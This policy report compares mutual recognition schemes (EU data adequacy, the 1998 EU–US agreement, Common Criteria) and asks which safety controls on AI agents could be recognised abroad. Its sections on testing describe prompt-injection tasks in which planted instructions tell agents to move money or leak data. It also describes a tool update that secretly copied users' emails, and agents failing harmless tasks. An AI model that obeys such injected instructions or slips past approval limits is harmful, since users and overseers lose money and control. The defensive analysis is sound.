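An EU adequacy decision recognises another country's rules, since companies there mostly go on following their own law. But the recognition is not always mutual. Saluste (2025), in *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII*, found that eleven of the fifteen countries and territories with decisions then in force also treated the EU as adequate. Five of the eleven were Andorra, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States had not recognised the EU in return.

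Even two matching decisions differ considerably from a product agreement, in which each side makes concessions. The EU's negotiators cannot accept a lower standard of data protection in exchange for market access, because the Court of Justice could annul the result. Some partners also have little to offer in return. Saluste notes that Canada and the United States have no legal mechanism for declaring another country adequate. Mistakes are also harder to undo than with products, because nobody can reliably recall personal data once a foreign company or agency has copied it.

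The EU and Japan came closest to true mutual recognition. On 23 January 2019 the Commission found Japan's protection adequate, and on the same day Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) recognised the EU. A Commission press release called this a "mutual adequacy arrangement", but legally it is two separate decisions. If the Court of Justice annulled the European one, the Japanese one could remain in force.

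Japan's data protection law had gaps that would have been difficult to reconcile with essential equivalence. Instead of asking parliament to rewrite the law, the PPC adopted Supplementary Rules, which bind Japanese companies but apply only to personal data they receive from the EU under the adequacy decision. In their 2019 version, the rules made five changes:

- Information about a person's sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership counts as sensitive data.
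- People can ask to see, correct or delete their data even if the company plans to erase it within six months. Japanese law then exempted such short-lived data.
- The company must record the purpose for which it received the data and keep to that purpose.
- The company needs a person's informed consent to send the data on to a third country, unless the PPC has recognised that country or a contract or similar binding arrangement ensures equivalent protection.
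- Data counts as anonymous only if the company has destroyed the information that would allow someone to reverse the process.

The fourth change also limits CBPR. Japan otherwise accepts the certificate for transfers, but the Commission's decision rules this out for data that came from the EU, because the Commission considers the certificate's protection clearly weaker. A travel agency in Osaka could therefore rely on the certificate to send a Japanese customer's details to a certified American company, but would need another basis to send a French customer's details.

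The Japanese government also gave written assurances about access by police and intelligence agencies, and the PPC agreed to handle Europeans' complaints about it. The EDPB's December 2018 opinion called the legal force of the Supplementary Rules essential and asked the Commission to keep monitoring it. The Commission's first review, in April 2023, was favourable. By then Japan had removed the six-month exemption from its general law, which gave its own residents one of the protections first written for Europeans.

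Supplementary rules are a practical way to close specific gaps while leaving most of a country's law unchanged. But companies must keep track of which data came from the EU, and in 2019 the Osaka agency's French customers had stronger rights than its Japanese ones. Foreign governments will not always be willing to explain that difference to their own voters.

### What trade law requires

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), has its own provision on recognition. Normally a WTO member must treat service suppliers from all other members equally well. Article VII lets a member recognise qualifications, licences or requirements met in some countries and not in others. It can do so by harmonising rules or otherwise, and by agreement or on its own initiative. In return, the member must:

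- give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable arrangement, or to show that their own requirements deserve recognition
- not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade
- notify the WTO of its recognition measures

Saluste argues that all EU adequacy decisions fall under Article VII. The Commission judges countries against set criteria, and a favourable decision authorises companies there to handle data from the EU. If Saluste is right, the EU and other WTO members should have notified the WTO of their adequacy decisions, but none has done so.

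The argument would partly help the EU. Several trade lawyers have accused it of breaching the duty of equal treatment, because a company in Uruguay can receive European data more cheaply than one in a country without an adequacy decision. Article VII permits this kind of advantage, but the EU would then have to show that other countries had a fair chance to obtain it. India has complained at the WTO that the Commission cannot explain exactly what standards a country must meet. Saluste thinks the EU would also need to show that the Commission's political and commercial criteria for choosing negotiating partners are objective.

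Saluste's argument is weakest where it moves from data transfers to service suppliers. Article VII concerns standards for the "authorization, licensing or certification of services suppliers", whereas an adequacy decision authorises a flow of data. A Uruguayan call centre could serve Spanish customers without an adequacy decision by using standard contractual clauses. Another scholar, Neha Mishra, applies Article VII only to the EU–US arrangement, in which companies certify themselves. Saluste's broader reading is plausible because the treaty does not define these terms, but no WTO panel has ruled on it.

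### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Mutual recognition agreements have been tried much more often for goods than for privacy. In May 1998 the EU and the United States signed one covering six sectors, each with its own annex. Business leaders had lobbied for one standard and one test valid everywhere, and some estimates put the savings above $1.5 billion. But for most sectors, the governments agreed only to recognise each other's tests. Each annex began with a transition period in which the regulators were to build confidence in one another.

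| Sector | Planned transition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In use since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | 24 months | In use since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In use from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in use; the EU suspended its obligations in January 2003 |
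| Medical devices | 3 years | Never in use; defunct since 2003 |
| Inspections of medicine factories | 3 years | Original annex never fully implemented; a revised one took effect in November 2017 |

Correia de Brito and colleagues calculated that the telecoms and electromagnetic annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade the agreement was meant to help. These annexes have at least been used regularly. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 bodies to assess telecoms equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* lists the first thirty decisions by the committee that runs the agreement, of which 24 added assessment bodies and two removed some. The Joint Committee (2020) was still deciding on electromagnetic testing bodies almost twenty years after that annex came into use.

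But the telecoms annex soon mattered less than its negotiators had expected. In 1998 the EU relaxed its rules and let manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant, so American companies needed recognised laboratories less. American boat builders also made little use of their annex, because they preferred the European certifiers they already worked with. That annex covered only safety, and it fell out of use after the EU added requirements on noise and emissions.

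Medical devices were harder because the two sides classified and checked them differently. The EU let manufacturers declare low-risk devices compliant, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed a wider range of devices itself. The annex's table of American device types alone ran to 21 pages. In December 2002 the FDA and its partners were still writing progress reports on the preparations, and by 2003 the annex was defunct. Regulators continued to cooperate informally, which may have reduced some costs for exporters.

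### Nineteen years to recognise an inspection

The annex on medicines covered factory inspections. An inspector might, for example, check the hygiene, equipment and records of a tablet factory in Ireland. Without recognition, American inspectors may have to visit the same factory and check much the same things. The annex did not oblige either side to accept the other's decisions on which medicines to approve.

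Under the 1998 annex, each side was to decide within three years whether the other's inspection system was equivalent. The FDA thought it had to examine each member state's laws and inspectorate separately, as well as EU law, and it wanted joint training and inspections first. It also complained that it had not received enough money for this work. An FDA official quoted by Correia de Brito and colleagues said the agency had refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for the sake of the trade balance. The two sides never completed the confidence-building programme.

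They cooperated on pilot projects in the following years, and a 2012 US law gave the FDA explicit authority to rely on foreign inspections. *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), describes what happened next. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA's inspections of certain human medicines were equivalent to its own. Recognition began on 1 November 2017, but at first the FDA accepted only some member states, including France, Italy and Sweden. It accepted Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last member state, that July. The FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026, 28 years after the original agreement was signed.

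EU authorities no longer repeat the FDA's inspections, and the EMA expects the FDA to rely on recognised European authorities. Importers of American medicines can also skip the usual tests in Europe if the manufacturer did them in the United States and supplies a certificate for each batch. Since October 2025, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in third countries, after considering the risks in each case. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines and plasma-derived medicines, and either side can inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

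Other agreements on medicines have had a mixed record too. When PharmTech reviewed the EU's seven agreements on factory inspections, including the new one with the United States, only those with Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland were fully operational.

Brexit let the United States and the United Kingdom choose which parts of the 1998 agreement to keep. In 2019 they copied the arrangements for telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility and medicine factories, as well as a separate arrangement on marine equipment, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative. They left out medical devices and electrical safety.

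### Security certificates for software

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. These products are closer to software agents than boats or tablets are. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about thirty countries accept certificates issued by other members, though some of them issue none themselves.

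The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly a product was evaluated, not how secure it is. At EAL2, a laboratory tests the product and examines basic information about its design. At EAL4, it also studies the detailed design and source code, and at EAL7 the developer must provide a formal, mathematical verification of the design.

In 2014, members lowered the general limit for accepting certificates from EAL4 to EAL2. They can still recognise certificates up to EAL4, but only if the evaluation follows a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, laboratories and companies have agreed for one type of product, such as disk encryption. Members wanted evaluations that were comparable, reproducible and affordable. A thorough evaluation depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so two good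 laboratories may judge the same source code differently. A shared list of tests makes such differences less likely.

Some European countries have accepted one another's certificates at higher evaluation levels for smart cards and similar devices, for which they had agreed on specialised evaluation methods. A bank card and a general-purpose operating system can therefore both have valid certificates, but foreign authorities may accept the card's as evidence of a much deeper evaluation.

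The arrangement has other limits. A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration, so a firewall may need a new evaluation after a major update. Members do not have to buy certified products, and they can refuse recognition where national law requires it, especially for systems that handle classified information. Governments seem unwilling to rely on foreign certificates for those systems, though they seem happy to do so for ordinary office software.

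### Conditions for success

Mutual recognition was easiest where the two sides already shared standards, as they did for marine equipment and increasingly for telecoms equipment. Under the Common Criteria, members accept each other's deeper evaluations when they have agreed exactly what a laboratory must test. The standards for medicine factories differed, so regulators had to spend years establishing that they were equivalent.

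Recognition is also easier when a product stays the same after its test. A lifeboat light does, but a medicine factory may replace its staff, suppliers or machines within months of an inspection. Recognition still works for factories because inspectors return and each batch has its own certificate. It can therefore work for a changing product, but only if someone keeps checking the product and the other country accepts those later checks.

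Inspectors' confidence in one another took the longest to build. The FDA assessed and accepted European inspectorates one by one, and the Common Criteria countries periodically review one another's certification bodies. These checks are expensive, and regulators pay for them while exporters may get most of the benefit. For medicine factories, regulators benefit too, because they can send their inspectors to countries whose factories they know less about.

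Finally, the successful agreements let a government withdraw recognition. The 1998 agreement allows the parties to remove a single laboratory, suspend a whole annex or terminate the agreement. The *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement on Marine Equipment* has separate articles on surveillance, suspension and an alert system. Removing one bad laboratory is much less disruptive than annulling an adequacy decision used by thousands of companies, so authorities can probably act sooner.

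The electrical safety annex shows that these conditions are not equally important. Household appliances and office machines are stable products, and the agreement had a suspension clause. But the EU and the United States disagreed about who should check the products. For most of them, the EU relied on the manufacturer's own declaration and on inspections after sale. The American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, required a test by a laboratory it had approved.

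Under the annex, authorities in the EU's member states were to assess their own laboratories on site, and OSHA was to rely on those assessments. OSHA instead insisted that only it could carry out the visits, according to the Commission's proposal in the Official Journal of the European Communities (2003). OSHA also asked for fees and rejected applications that were incomplete or not in English. The annex's text supports the EU's position, but OSHA had some reason for doubt. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the European side had passed on applications from fifteen member states with little review.

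The EU suspended the annex in full, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) records, although Correia de Brito and colleagues write that neither side did so. The Council's two main reasons were that the United States had not followed the agreed procedure for recognising European laboratories and had failed to maintain legal authority for OSHA to rely on European assessments. The suspension released the EU from a one-sided arrangement but did not persuade OSHA to change its methods. It probably put little pressure on the United States, because American manufacturers could still sell most of these products in Europe based on their own declarations.

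The EU later asked OSHA to consider accepting manufacturers' declarations too. OSHA refused, and its head defended the existing system as reliable and cost-effective (Safety+Health, *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*). In January 2019, sixteen years after the suspension, the European Commission proposed negotiating a new agreement on conformity assessment with the United States. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)15* (2019), the Commission conceded that the 1998 agreement "does not function properly for all of the sectors covered".

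## Which safety controls on agents could be recognised abroad?

Controls that work outside the AI model, such as a spending limit that a payment service enforces, are the easiest to recognise abroad. A foreign authority can check the limit against an exact requirement, and the evidence stays valid when the model changes. Tests of an agent's behaviour are the hardest to recognise, because the results depend on the model, the language, the choice of tasks and whoever marks them. Mutual recognition agreements also worked best where products were stable and tests were agreed.

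A foreign authority also has to know whether a piece of evidence concerns the model, the provider's organisation or a deployment, meaning one agent with its particular tools, limits and users. The same model can serve thousands of different agents. Evidence about the organisation might cover, for example, whether staff can be reached by phone at night. In the pram example, the US developer could supply evidence about the model, but only the Singapore firm could show how much its agent can spend.

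### Identity and registration

An agent's identity lets a shop or regulator find out who is responsible for it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare this to number plates and vehicle registries, which connect cars to drivers.

A German regulator would need evidence that the registrar had checked the Singapore firm. This evidence about the organisation should be fairly easy to accept, since companies already have official registrations. The regulator would also need evidence about the deployment, showing that the identifier belongs to the agent in question. This is harder to provide because the same software may be running for thousands of shoppers at once. Chan and colleagues call each running copy an instance, with its own user, history,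 memory and tools.

Engineers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and an instance of it, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The report comes from a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's protocols. If the purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare prices, a shop that asks "who is this?" could be asking about the software, either instance of it, or the shopper.

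Usually the shop doesn't need to know all of this. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove it has authority to do something without revealing who gave it that authority. There are good reasons to withhold the user's name. An agent looking for a flight might know that its user has a medical condition and is going to a job interview they haven't told their employer about. If the agent shows the same identifier to every website, the websites could combine what they know about the user.

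Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. An identity scheme that names the provider openly but leaves the user's name with an intermediary would probably be the easiest to recognise abroad. Countries would still need to agree on when the intermediary must disclose the name.

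### What a signed credential proves

A foreign shop cannot telephone a registrar or laboratory every time an agent visits. A signed credential, which is a digital document that anyone can check, would make this unnecessary. For the spending limit, it could work like this:

1. The Singaporean laboratory writes a claim, for example that version 3.1 of the agent asks the user before paying more than €200. It adds the test date and an expiry date.
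2. The laboratory signs the claim with its private key, a secret number that only it holds.
3. The agent presents the credential to a German shop.
4. The shop checks the signature with the laboratory's public key, which anyone can look up, and checks that the laboratory has not revoked the credential.
5. The agent signs a fresh message with its own key, which the credential names. This stops another agent from using a copy of the credential.

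If all the checks pass, the shop knows that someone with the laboratory's key signed this text, that nobody has altered it since, and that the agent holds the right key.

A valid signature does not prove that the claim is true. The laboratory may have tested badly, or the firm may have changed the agent after the test without changing its key. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by their clients. They give the example of TRUSTe, a privacy certifier that skipped annual reviews, and cite a 2009 study by Edelman which found that websites with TRUSTe's certification were significantly less trustworthy than websites without it. The likely reason is that dubious websites had the most to gain from a seal.

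Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate could cover which tools an agent can use, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles sensitive information. They argue that it should include only what someone can feasibly know, and that it may be hard to say anything useful about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. It is therefore better to certify that an agent has no access to email than to certify that it is safe.

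Even when a claim is true, the shop must still decide whether to let the agent in. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes this point about the new identity systems, which will show a website who is visiting but not whether to admit them. Cryptography also cannot determine which foreign laboratories to trust, so the German authority would have to decide that itself.

### Permission limits and human approval

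A permission limit restricts which tools an agent can use and what it can do with them. The evidence for it is a description of the agent's settings and a test in which the agent tries to exceed them, so it mainly concerns the deployment. But if the limit is only a line in the model's instructions, such as "ask before spending more than €200", the evidence also depends on the model, because a malicious web page might cause the model to ignore those instructions. If the payment service blocks larger payments unless the shopper approves them, the limit holds whatever the model does.

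Standards for proving a user's authorisation could make such limits easier to check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates", signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, explains that a checkout mandate covers what the user wants to buy and a payment mandate covers how the user wants to pay. Both begin as open mandates that contain only conditions, such as a budget. When the agent has a final basket, they become closed mandates for that basket and the exact amount.

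A shopper who wants a pram for under €400 would therefore sign open mandates with that budget. If the agent found one for €180, it could close the mandates itself, because the price is below the firm's €200 threshold. For a €350 pram, it would need the shopper to approve the final basket. A basket costing €450 would exceed the budget in the mandates, so the payment provider could reject it.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, turns the shopper's authorisation into evidence that shops, card networks and banks can check without relying on the agent provider's records. Each of them can be shown only the details it needs. This is the most promising kind of evidence for use abroad, because a German bank could check the pram purchase without trusting anyone in Singapore. But it proves only what the shopper authorised. The pram may still be unsafe, or the shopper may have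 misunderstood the conditions. Agents that do other things, such as deleting files or sending emails, need other limits.

Human approval is harder to certify. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer" made up of a system that detects when someone should intervene and an interface through which that person can do so. A foreign authority would need to know which actions trigger a request for approval, whether the agent can bypass that request, and whether the person sees enough to make a decision. It would need to examine only the deployment if shoppers approve their own purchases, but if a lender's employees approve loans, it would also need to examine the lender, because the employees need enough time and the power to refuse.

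Records of actual use are needed to tell whether approvers ever press the "reject" button, since a laboratory test can show only that it works. IMDA warns that approvers may stop paying attention, so an authority that accepted foreign evidence about the trigger and the button would probably still want local evidence of how approvers behave.

Complying with a common protocol does not prove that an agent has a human approval step. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), and found that none defines when a decision must go to a human. MCP lets a tool ask the user for information during a task, but this feature does not require approval for risky actions. The paper's criteria are for groups of agents that make decisions together, so they are stricter than a purchasing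 agent needs. A company can also add an approval step on top of any of the protocols.

### Logs, shutdown and monitoring

An activity log records what an agent did so that someone can reconstruct it later. A foreign authority would need evidence that the log is complete, that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and that the provider keeps it long enough. The first two concern the deployment and the third the organisation.

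A log can reveal tampering if each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone deletes or changes an entry, the codes no longer match, but they cannot reveal an action that the agent never logged. Kang and Diponegoro found that neither MCP nor A2A defines a tamper-evident log. An extension to A2A gives related messages a common reference number, which helps investigators put events in order but does not protect the record. Work on a common standard has barely begun. The IETF meeting that Flanagan attended included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do and on whose behalf.

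A German authority could accept a foreign certificate that an agent keeps proper logs. But after an incident, the authority needs the logs themselves. If they are held in Singapore, it needs a legal way to obtain them, which the certificate doesn't provide.

A drill is the best way to test whether an agent can be stopped. The laboratory could let the agent begin a purchase, tell the firm to stop it, and measure the time until the agent's last action. It should also check that any other agents started by the first one stop. Chan and colleagues note that an identifier could link these to the original agent. Besides this evidence about the deployment, the German authority would need evidence about the organisation, above all that someone in Singapore would act on a request from Germany in the middle of the night.

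Host countries can reduce their dependence on the provider. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents' traffic, so that an online service could shut out agents in an emergency while still serving human customers. Shops could also turn away an agent whose credential has been revoked, but only if they check for revocation. Basic questions about revocation remain open. In a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards institute NIST asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

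Monitoring in use is meant to catch failures that earlier tests missed. Evidence that it works mostly concerns the organisation: who reads the alerts, how quickly they respond, and what they have found. A single certificate is of little use because it can show only that the firm had good procedures on the day it was assessed. Regular reports in an agreed format would be more useful. Recognition of medicine factories similarly relies on repeated inspections and a certificate for each batch.

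### Do test results carry over?

Tests before release examine how an agent behaves, for example whether it gives away a card number when a web page contains an instruction to do so. The results apply to both the model and its deployment, since the same model may behave differently with other tools. The best information on whether such results carry over between countries comes from three joint exercises by the national AI safety institutes, whose network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

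In the first exercise, a pilot, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results, according to NIST. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025)). The third was about agents.

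*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on this third exercise, which involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes put together 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

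Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, such as to send the user's money to someone else. The rest were vague or unintentionally risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated. Two models acted as agents, and human annotators decided whether they had passed. Two other models judged the results so the institutes could see how often automated judges agreed with people.

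| Approximate result | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks passed by Model A (larger) | 33% | 57% |
| Tasks passed by Model B (smaller) | 14% | 35% |
| Judge C disagreed with humans | 15% | 36% |
| Judge D disagreed with humans | 23% | 41% |

Results varied considerably between the nine languages tested, which did not include German, but there was no consistent pattern. English had a slight advantage overall, which came from Model A and not Model B. Each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, and some translations broke the simulated tools, so the exact ranking of languages means little. The differences are still large enough that an authority should not accept a test in one language as evidence about another.

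The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use a tool. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. From the pass rate alone, a regulator could not tell whether an agent was dangerous or just bad at the tasks.

The automated judges were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin both judges were stricter than people. In one task, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But people also disagreed with each other about some cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Two competent laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same record of an agent's actions.

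Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, and the other institutes annotated the results in their own languages. This design allows comparisons between languages, but it cannot show whether two laboratories working separately would get the same result, which the German authority would most like to know.

The part on hacking skills came closer to answering that question, because the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia each ran tests from the same starting settings. They gave two models two sets of security puzzles, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate but not the other's.

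Repeated attempts at the same puzzle often had different outcomes. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so with 39. If two laboratories had each tried one of these puzzles once, one could honestly have reported success and the other failure. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, but that another five reduced it little further.

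These findings suggest that countries should recognise a test only if it follows an agreed method, with fixed tasks, settings, languages and number of attempts. The Common Criteria countries adopted a similar rule for deeper security evaluations of software. No agreed international method exists yet for testing agents. In July 2026, the network completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing results. It does not cover tests of agents, but notes that many of its practices also apply to them.

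The network plans further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British AISI's account of a meeting in Seoul. In the meantime, the German authority could use part of the Singaporean laboratory's work. It could take over the full test records, have its own experts mark a sample, and run additional tests only where the records left gaps. This would be cheaper than repeating all the tests, and it would show how far the authority's judgements differ from the laboratory's.

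### Can the technical standards work together?

Standards for identifying and connecting agents are further along than standards for testing them. On 26 June 2026, China announced seven national documents, the GB/Z 185-2026 series. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a report for European companies and standards bodies, lists their subjects:

- general architecture
- identity codes
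- identity management
- descriptions of what an agent can do
- ways for agents to find one another
- interaction between agents
- use of external tools

The documents are guidance, but China's standards authority plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilot tests. SESEC expects that all agents operating in China may then need a code, which would include foreign ones.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that, under the standards, a registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke those credentials. Two agents must check each other's identity before they interact. These controls would establish an agent's identity and provide part of the means to stop it, but a registered agent may still behave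 badly.

Outside China, MCP and A2A are the best-known protocols. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that MCP supports over 170,000 tools. Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Its eight top-tier members, all American companies, each have a seat on the governing board, while the other members share one. This may make some governments reluctant to base legal requirements on the protocols.

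Using a standard protocol also doesn't guarantee security. MCP's method for letting agents log in to protected tools was optional when it was introduced, and developers found it hard to implement. A study cited by Bucknall and colleagues tested tool servers that used a login and found that 96.6% had a flaw in how they registered new users' software. MCP has since moved to a different method but still permits the old one so that existing tools keep working. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposal for a rival trust system, A2A does not yet standardise agents' identities, chains of delegation between agents, or trust between organisations' systems.

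The standards for proving a user's authorisation are still under development. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. A second group is working on how agents authenticate themselves and prove that they may act for someone. The digital identity wallets that EU countries are introducing could provide the underlying proof of who the user is. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD both favour this.

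Many of these standards do different jobs and could in principle be combined. The *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes that an agent verify another agent's identity through a separate system before opening an ordinary A2A connection. The agent could do the same before using an MCP tool. A Chinese identity code could perhaps be used for this check. Verifiable Intent does not depend on any particular protocol, so the pram shopper's authorisation could accompany the purchase in either case.

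But the Chinese series also has its own rules for messages between agents and for using tools, which overlap with A2A and MCP. The Chinese ministry considers the foreign protocols insufficient for the industry's needs and does not describe a connection to them in its explanation. Engineers could probably build software to translate the messages, but German shops and authorities would still have to decide whether to trust the Chinese registry.

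### The purchasing agent after three changes

Suppose the laboratory in Singapore has assessed all seven controls on the purchasing agent with English-speaking users, and the German authority has accepted the results. The Singapore firm then switches to a new version of the US model, adds a new payment tool and opens the service to German speakers. The table shows which evidence would still be valid after each change if it happened alone. The entries are inferred from how the controls work, not taken from existing rules.

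| Evidence | New model version | New payment tool | German-language users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and registration | Keep the firm's; update the version number | Keep the firm's; add the tool's supplier | Keep |
| Spending limit | Keep if the payment service enforces it; otherwise renew | Renew | Keep if the payment service enforces it; otherwise renew |
| Human approval | Renew if the model decides when to ask | Renew | Renew for the German screen |
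| Activity log | Check a sample | Check that it covers the new tool | Keep; review the handling of personal data |
| Means to stop the agent | Check briefly | Renew | Keep; add a contact for German authorities |
| Behaviour tests | Renew | Renew for purchases | Renew in German |
| Monitoring in use | Keep the procedures; watch more closely at first | Add payment problems | Add staff who read German |

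A new model version affects the behaviour tests most, because the new model may be better on average but still fail against an attack that the old one resisted. Controls in the ordinary software around the model are mostly unaffected, which is a practical reason to put limits there.

The change to the payment tool could defeat the spending limit, even though it looks smaller. If the new tool offers payment in instalments, a €390 pram would become three payments of €130, each below the €200 threshold, and the agent might never ask the shopper. The earlier test result would hold only for the old tool. The drill for stopping the agent also needs repeating, because an instalment may go out after the agent has stopped.

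A tool can also change after the firm has added it. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial tool that let agents send email through the service Postmark. It gained trust over 15 versions, and then its developer secretly added code that copied users' emails to an outside server. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of each tool, and the evidence should lapse when that version changes, however good the supplier's record.

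The payment service needs no change for German-speaking users, but they do need an approval screen they can understand. The behaviour tests also need to include requests, web pages and malicious instructions in German. Translating the English tasks would be a reasonable start, provided that native speakers check the translations. The joint exercise showed how easily a translated task can stop matching the tool it is meant to use.

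If the firm makes all three changes at once, it has to test them together. Separate tests of the new model in English and the old model in German would not show how the new model reacts to a malicious instruction in a German payment message. The laboratory could limit the work by focusing on purchases, since they involve all three changes.

Chan and colleagues leave open when certifiers should revoke a certificate, but they note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it operates. Certifiers could issue a separate credential for each claim, with its own expiry date and a list of changes that would end it early. The credential for the behaviour tests would list the model version, tools and languages, which the credential for the firm's identity would not need.

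This solution works only if the firm knows about every change. The US developer could update the model without telling the firm, unless their contract guarantees a fixed version or advance notice. If the developer released a new version every three months, the firm would need four rounds of behaviour tests a year. After an update, the German authority could still rely on the earlier evidence about the firm's identity and a spending limit that the payment service enforces.

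## Which recognition schemes for AI exist or have been proposed?

No scheme in use would oblige the German authority to accept the Singaporean laboratory's evidence, even about a spending limit that a payment service enforces. Three American states have clauses for accepting federal AI standards, and the EU has one for accepting foreign assessment bodies, but there is no sign that anyone has used them. Companies can obtain certificates for how they manage AI, and some publish reports in a common international format, but neither replaces an assessment that a law requires.

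| Scheme | What others would rely on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses in California, New York and Illinois laws | Federal rules | Enacted, apparently unused |
| Illinois liability bill | An EU code of practice | Proposed |
| AI annexes to CBPR | A company's practices | Proposed |
| Dubai certification framework | An assessment of an AI system | Established; addition of CBPR requirements announced |
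| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | In use |
| Article 39 of the EU AI Act | A foreign assessment body | Enacted, apparently unused |
| Item 12 of China's Opinions on agents | Test and certification results | Policy aim |
| Portable compliance labels | Standardised data about a model | Proposed |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | A company's own report | In use, but without recognition |

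### Federal rules in place of state rules

If Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents, the US developer in the pram example might have to report the same incident to Washington and to three states. The states' frontier AI laws contain clauses meant to avoid this. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three work in the same basic way:

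1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's own, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead of the state's rules files a declaration with the agency.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the corresponding state duties for as long as it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

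A state that accepts a federal standard can therefore still punish a company for violating that standard. The EU has less control after an adequacy decision because it depends mostly on the foreign country's regulator. The third step can also make federal guidance binding. Such guidance is normally voluntary, but a developer that chooses to follow designated guidance violates state law if it later departs from it.

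In California and New York, the clauses cover only reports of critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone. The California Legislature allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal standard even if developers then report only to the federal government, so the state might have to wait for a federal agency to pass on news of an incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the RAISE Act, also allows the state to accept a federal standard, but it requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

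The states' deadlines also differ. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If a future federal rule allowed ten days, California could accept it as stricter than its own, but New York and Illinois would have trouble calling it substantially equivalent, since it would give developers more than three times as long. Developers would report to the federal government and still have to report separately to those two states.

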